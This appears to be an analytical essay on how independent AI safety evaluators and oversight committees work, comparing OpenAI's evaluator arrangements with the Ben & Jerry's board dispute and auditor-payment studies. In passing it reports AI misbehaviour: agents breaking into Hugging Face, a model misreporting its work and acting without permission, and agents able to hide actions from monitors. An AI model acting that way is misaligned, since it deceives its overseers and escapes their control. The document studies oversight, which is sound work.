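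Several American states, many with laws against boycotts of Israel, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the business in Israel and the territories to him. He did not receive the English trademarks, but he received the Hebrew brand names and the right to register Arabic ones, so he no longer needed a licence that the directors could refuse to renew.

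The independent directors sued Unilever a week or so later. They had a contract to enforce, but Unilever had already completed the transfer. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The board chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could reject her choices only on reasonable grounds. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked their public statements. Unilever denied both allegations.

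In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. Magnum, now the owner of Ben & Jerry's, limited directors to nine years of service, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It required the remaining directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead. In early 2026, the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge these changes, and the lawsuit was still open that May.

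### How much damage the directors did

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors caused "double trouble", harming Unilever's investors while bringing about the sales they had wanted to stop. The harm to investors is difficult to measure. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days of the announcement and, by Gioino's estimate, by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, both far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

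But Unilever also reported disappointing results three days after the announcement, when rising commodity prices were reducing its expected margins. Its shares fell again in January 2022 after an unsuccessful bid for the consumer-health business of the drug company GSK. Press reports linked the later departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to that bid and to the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so the ice-cream dispute may have contributed to his departure. By Gioino's count, the state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever shares, less than 1% of the company's value of about $150 billion at the time.

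A better estimate would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies in the three days between the announcement and the results. Without that estimate, we can more safely say that the directors caused Unilever lawsuits, political trouble and a great deal of distraction than that they caused a loss of billions.

The directors more clearly failed the mission, at least by their own standards. They won some money for Palestinian farmers but left Zinger in a stronger position than before. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors had also strayed from their mandate, because the company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan" and its earlier priorities had nothing to do with Israel.

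The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) attributes the failure of such arrangements to a parent company that can mistreat its subsidiary without effective checks. On this view, the directors of Ben & Jerry's needed stronger legal protection, whereas Fried and Reiter think investors need a way to remove such directors. The facts fit both readings. The directors took on a dispute that their mandate may not have covered, and they lost because Unilever could give away the business they were arguing about.

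An ice-cream maker's social mission also differs from safety oversight. Many of the people who punished Unilever objected to what the directors were trying to achieve. Few customers object to safe AI, and if a developer loses customers by delaying a model, the more likely reason is that a rival's model is available sooner. Fried and Reiter suggest that the ice-cream maker's directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A safety committee can be self-righteous too, but two more months of testing may produce a result that others can check, such as the reason a model ignores its limits.

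The case is more useful for what it shows about the limits of directors' power. Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's Israeli business out of the directors' control, much as Microsoft's offer would have moved OpenAI's research out of its board's control. Similarly, a safety committee that forbids its own company to release a model cannot stop the engineers from building a similar one elsewhere.

### OpenAI's decisions in September 2026

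OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had fallen short on safety. Israel National News, in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, reported that the company had also temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models.

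Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* summarises a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the faults. The new model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

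These reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, without specifying whether the Safety and Security Committee demanded it, approved it or was only told about it. They also leave the committee's role in the pause in training unclear. Management normally makes the first decision on a release, and the official who explained this one was a manager, so management more likely made it, though this is an inference. The committee could itself have halted the release, and it could probably have required the pause in training because it also oversees safety in model development.

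The committee may have affected the result even if it never gave an order, because executives who expect it to block a model have little reason to propose a launch. But they may equally have made the decision without thinking about the committee.

It is also unclear whether the decision went against investors. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had just added two more models, so it still had new products to sell. Researchers and officials had been calling for stronger oversight since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another incident could have cost stockholders more than a cancelled release. A board that cared only about profit might have made the same choice, although OpenAI did give up a more capable model the day before its annual developers' conference.

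### What two public crises can show

The OpenAI crisis shows that legal independence from investors is not enough. The directors had about as much of it as the law allows, yet they gave in within less than a week. Both cases also show that people charged with protecting a mission can set it back. They cannot show how often this happens, because outsiders mostly hear about conflicts that escalated.

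Suppose directors at several companies object to twenty profitable plans. Executives accept ten objections, the directors quietly drop eight, and two lead to public fights. An outsider who sees only the fights might conclude that objecting is disastrous, although half the objections succeeded. If the executives had accepted one objection and the directors had dropped seventeen, the outsider would see the same two fights. The hidden cases could therefore support either Fried and Reiter's critics or the pessimists who expect directors to give in.

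A few quiet cases have become public through lawsuits. Ben & Jerry's directors described the Waterbury plant in their 2022 complaint against Unilever, and Zico Kolter testified at the Musk trial about the OpenAI committee's two requests for a delay. These aren't a fair sample either, because people who gave in without an argument have less reason to say so in court. The Waterbury story supported the directors' claim to have real power, and Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI answer the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

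Outsiders do not know whether the executives wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra when the test results arrived. If the executives did and the committee stopped them, the case would be good evidence that directors can prevail over commercial pressure without a public crisis. The committee's minutes might show whether that happened, and California's attorney general could ask about it at his quarterly meetings with the company.

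## The terms on which outside evaluators work at AI companies

Outside evaluators can tell directors about dangers that executives have missed or played down, but the company under review chooses the evaluators and controls much of what they see. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of both companies promised evaluators access close to an employee's. Companies and evaluators argued over the details throughout that autumn.

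### How a company can influence an evaluator

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it, for instance by giving it too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, an assessment often needs at least twenty. A team with four days will mostly run tests it has already built. It might notice that a model sometimes works around its operators' limits, but it probably wouldn't find out why.

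The contract governs what the evaluator may say afterwards. Reuters saw one such contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies in every industry use such clauses, and AI developers have valuable secrets. But a person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that what a company considers secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Suppose evaluators find that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of how its developer rewarded it in training. The details of the reward scheme would be their best evidence, but they would also be valuable to a competitor.

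Evaluators also have to consider whether developers will keep inviting them. METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, were unusually frank about this. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that they had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

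They had no fee to protect, but they wanted companies to keep giving evaluators access. That aim was public-spirited, yet it gave them the same incentive a fee would have. Readers cannot tell how much the tone changed without seeing the earlier drafts.

Some evaluators may also hope for a job at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change that.

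### Anthropic, Accenture and METR

Dario Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within a week, Anthropic chose Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will supply the evaluators. NPR reports that they will have access similar to an employee's.

Besides earning its fee and, as Stanciuc reported, using Claude Code heavily, Accenture works with another part of Anthropic to get large companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. If Faculty reported that Claude could not be trusted with, say, a bank's payments, Accenture's consultants might lose contracts to install it. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

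Accenture's size gives it some protection. Even if Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would average $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A firm that large can afford to lose a client and may worry more about its reputation. Losing Anthropic would presumably do more harm to Faculty, whose staff write the reports.

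Anthropic's terms depend on how well it knows the evaluator. It told Reuters in October that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models operate. A new firm might well mistake a fault in its own test for a danger in the model, but a right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to point that out. A right to approve also lets Anthropic block a correct report. A new firm that hopes to become trusted also has a reason to make its early reports agreeable. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts Faculty as new.

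CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which planned to try "elements" of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. METR takes no fees from AI companies, so its donors pay for its staff. It has argued that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, but it has had less access than that at OpenAI.

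### The argument over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets, but a small evaluator such as METR, which has fewer than fifty full-time staff, would struggle to supply a separate team for each developer.

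One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic told Reuters it was not accurate to say that it had sought significant control in all of its discussions, which does not rule out that it did so in some. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

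METR and Redwood had worked under stricter terms that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

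The pilot is good evidence that evaluators with inside access can find faults a company has missed. But the public could not judge from the summary how serious the remaining faults were. METR had told readers more a few months earlier, when it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from the redactions it disclosed, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator can make such a statement without revealing secrets, and if it cannot do so honestly, the omission is also informative to readers.

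OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay, because attackers could exploit a weakness that is published before it is fixed. But if the delay ran past a model's launch, customers would start using the model without knowing about the fault.

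### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, just after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord on AI safety that it had signed in September.

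METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this arrangement was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will send six people for four months. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

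In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the choice of all four evaluators but thought Goodfire's task looked much like contract work. He also pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could therefore do its job well without learning that executives had skipped a required test.

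Sam Altman had promised "employee-like" access in September. In an NPR interview reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, listed what was missing. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over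 time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say over who investigates it and sets different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Some of the differences are reasonable, since a team checking OpenAI's tests needs different material from a team studying a training run. Some screening is reasonable because the evaluators will see code and data that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. But a company that screens evaluators for security risks can also reject an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it.

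### What Transluce and Apollo may publish

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI will not pay Transluce, but it will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. It must approve each person and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

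Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction would apply to the launch example used throughout until the developer released the model. If Transluce found that the unreleased model hid its mistakes in one task out of five, and that an older, released model did so in one out of a hundred, it could publish only the result about the older model.

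The directors would learn more, because the complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly if that is not enough. This lets evaluators bypass executives who would prefer a less critical report. Access to the committee is probably the most useful term in the agreement, if the committee's part-time members have the time and expertise to act on what they receive.

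Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose OpenAI's intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because the data might look bad. Apollo would have difficulty proving that OpenAI had broken that promise, since it would not have seen the withheld data.

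Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that the monitors missed a deception last month. The rule protects readers from gossip and employees from being misquoted, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

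Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained in public, writing in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

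According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI first planned to give. Chen said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

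Chen and Meinke agree on more than their tone suggests. Chen confirmed that the access covers a single run of reinforcement learning, and Meinke complains that one run is too little. Apollo's task includes assessing whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' control and whether models have tried to do so while working inside OpenAI. One large run can provide good evidence about the rewards used in that run, but it is a poor basis for judging what other models have done in months of internal use.

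### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some weeks before it announced the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

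OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedded evaluators. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers told evaluators something that company policy forbade them to share. OpenAI would then have enforced a real rule, and the researchers would still have lost their jobs over a conversation with evaluators. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches that did not involve evaluators.

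The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, whichever account is right. An engineer who knows about a fault seldom knows exactly what the policy allows. She can stay silent at no risk to herself, or speak to an evaluator and perhaps lose her job and some of her shares. The approved list that governs Apollo's conversations might help an engineer who is on it, because she knows she may talk, but it doesn't help colleagues who aren't.

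All three researchers later criticised the terms of the November pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that while evaluators were negotiating for small improvements in access, he asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given that promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Donors have promised it enough money that it can refuse payment, or lose a client, and still pay its staff. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024.

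An outside evaluator still needs access to the client's models. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of AI companies' products, gave it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by government institutes. It distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the funding, computing power, data and model access on which the evaluation depends. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's permission. The same criterion explains why the paper treats a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, but treats free computing power, which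 a provider can withdraw after a critical report, as only partly the evaluator's own.

As Bak-Coleman argued, some of the wealthy people behind the charities that fund evaluators also invest in AI companies. Readers cannot tell from METR's $71 million total alone whether any of its donors do. If a donor gave an evaluator $10 million and owned $1 billion of shares in the company under review, a report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost him $50 million, five times his gift. He might want it published anyway, since people who fund AI safety research presumably care about safety. But a reader deciding how far to trust a mild report would still want to know about the shares.

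Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million round in August. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information reported, but Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of being bought by an AI company gives an evaluator a much stronger reason to please that company than any fee could.

### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

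The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define what an independent evaluation needs in a standard called AEF-1. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, so evaluators wrote the standard for themselves. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of its practical conditions, an evaluator needs enough access to put its own questions to a model, and ideally to examine the model's internal workings. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. It must decide for itself what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

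AEF-1 also requires that the developer has not exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators fill in a checklist on these points and can publish it with their results.

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that works mainly through disclosure. SecureBio had four days for its assessment, not the twenty that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. It could still publish the assessment, and outsiders learned about the four days from its checklist, so readers can decide how much weight to give the findings. The developer has no obligation to allow more time for the next model.

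The Forum went further in its open letter on embedded evaluation, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Besides independence, the letter calls for broad access, control by evaluators over their findings, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's November pilots fall well short of the condition on access and only partly meet the one on control over findings. Protection from retaliation is harder to judge, because a company can stop inviting a critic without giving a reason.

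### Objections to the standard

After Bak-Coleman criticised the letter in November, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, the only reply he reports. He was not reassured, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes what he considers its loopholes. His hypothetical evaluator helped found an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the evaluator through a charity. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there, and he writes a favourable report and accepts. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

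Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is about employment. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. He cites Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and other companies. Cunningham's earlier job does not appear in that report's checklist. Bak-Coleman also cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI's persuasive powers and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o, a model he had helped OpenAI assess.

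None of this shows that either man softened a finding. But the Forum could easily close the gap by asking about the past four years. Unlike a ban on recent employees, disclosure would not keep anyone out of a small field.

A pending job offer is more worrying than a past job, because the evaluator can still lose it. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have revealed the talks voluntarily, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own page of disclosures, though AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts arguably obliged it to. The case therefore shows a problem with the checklist's wording more than a lack of candour by METR. Still, disclosure was a weak remedy. METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment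 until the talks ended, and with almost fifty staff it could probably have found a replacement.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under review but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from working there. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor gains from a harsh report, so its influence could bias an evaluator against the developer. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

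AEF-1's checklist covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but the sister and father in Bak-Coleman's story fall outside it. Such family ties are common in a field this small. In 2022 the charity Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, one of the charity's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. METR has been a separate organisation since late 2023, so the grants are weak evidence about its present independence. But they show how a tie can run from a developer's founder through a marriage and a charity to an evaluator, without anyone in the chain holding conflicting shares or two jobs. A checklist cannot name every such chain, but a broader question, such as METR's test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust the work less, can catch them if the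 person answering is honest.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, and some donors would refuse to say. It could still ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget to declare holdings in AI companies, and publish the names of those who decline. Donors who object can give elsewhere, and losing their money would hurt a small evaluator far more than it would hurt METR.

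His objection about future access is the hardest to answer, and the report on the Hugging Face attack supports it. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI and disclosed what had influenced their drafting, but they still wrote with the hope of being invited back in mind. Disclosure normally helps readers by letting them choose an evaluator without the conflict. Readers don't have that option here, because every outside group that tests unreleased models needs a developer's permission to see the next one.

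## Whether payment by the reviewed company changes what reviewers report

AI companies can put pressure on their reviewers in several ways, but pressure doesn't always change a report. Economists have measured how payment affects the findings of pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and drug researchers, who for decades have taken money from the companies they judge. On average, the findings favour whoever pays. The effect is sometimes small and depends heavily on who chooses the reviewer and how easily others can check the work.

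### What a reviewer stands to lose

Imagine a reviewer who cares only about money. She has discovered that a client's new model sometimes works around its operators' limits, and she can either report this plainly or soften it into a minor concern. A plain report might cost her the client. A soft one might cost her her reputation if the truth came out later. She will report the fault plainly when

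q × R > p × V

Here q is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and R is the business the reviewer would then lose. An unsoftened report raises her chance of losing the client by p, and V is what that client is worth to her.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer has fifty clients, each worth $2 million to her, and that reporting a fault plainly adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the client under review. The expected cost of reporting is $600,000. If she softens the report, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes her and half of her other 49 clients leave. That would cost her $49 million, so the expected cost of softening is $2.45 million, and she reports the fault. A reviewer with three clients would lose one of the other two if exposed, at a cost of $2 million. Her expected cost of softening is $100,000, so she softens the report.

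Richer clients would not change either decision, because both sides of the formula would rise together. The decisions depend on how many other clients would leave over a soft report. On these figures, a reviewer needs more than thirteen clients before honesty is more profitable. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist that works only for them cannot have that many clients. Accenture has thousands, but most of them hire it for other work and might not leave over a soft report on an AI model.

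Pooled payment lowers p, because a client that doesn't pay the reviewer can't punish her by stopping the fee, though it may still be able to keep her from reviewing its next model. Independent rechecking raises q. If a second team rechecks one report in five and always finds the fault, q rises from 5% to 24%. The table applies both remedies to the reviewer with three clients.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of softening (q × R) | Expected cost of reporting (p × V) | Her choice |
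|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays her | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | 30% × $2m = $600,000 | Soften |
| Pool pays, but client can refuse her access next time | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | 10% × $2m = $200,000 | Soften |
| Pool pays and assigns her, and client must admit her | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | 1% × $2m = $20,000 | Report |
| Client chooses and pays, with rechecks | 24% × $2m = $480,000 | 30% × $2m = $600,000 | Soften |
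| Pool pays, client can refuse access, with rechecks | 24% × $2m = $480,000 | 10% × $2m = $200,000 | Report |

In this example, neither rechecking nor a pool that leaves the client in control of access works alone, but the two work together. Different numbers would give different results. The model also leaves out conscience, which keeps many reviewers honest even when it is against their own interests, and two ways a report can be too lenient without the reviewer weighing her interests. She may sincerely persuade herself of a kinder view, or the client may have chosen her because she was already lenient.

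### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

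Everyone involved told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost the auditor about $800, so many auditors presumably skipped some readings.

Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile mills, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

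- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

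Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know that this might happen. The auditors put 7% of these factories above the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges put 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of the readings.

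The new system reduced false passes by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors working under it still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system. Better auditors volunteering for the trial therefore can't explain the improvement. These firms already knew how to take a correct reading, and they did so more often when it was safe and worthwhile.

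Factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was only slightly over. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

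The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every factory under the new system received the whole package, and there were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also thought that some parts would do little alone. If a central fund paid but the factory still chose the auditor, the factory could choose a lenient one. If nobody rechecked the readings, the factory could secretly pay the auditor. The fee also nearly doubled, which gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

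Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Under that system, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump under the old one. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients. Both comparisons are better evidence for checking an auditor's work than for changing who pays him.

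Two features of Gujarat made rechecking easy. A pollution reading has a correct value that another team can measure a week or two later, whereas two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous or a harmless mistake. Gujarat also had a willing regulator. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which supports studies of development policy, notes that the regulator approved the changes and had people on the study team. An AI company could refuse access to an evaluator assigned by researchers without such backing.

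### Credit ratings before and after a change of payer

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies graded the same bonds while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher grade on average. Afterwards S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good grade. Since Moody's graded the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change.

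S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a single category. The increase saved a typical borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. This was a much smaller distortion than the false pollution readings in Gujarat. S&P had a well-known name to protect, and anyone could compare its ratings with Moody's.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. This is a reason to doubt one possible defense of S&P, that paying customers told it more about their finances and so made its grades more accurate. If closer contact had mainly given the agency better information, the firms with longer relationships should also have defaulted less often.

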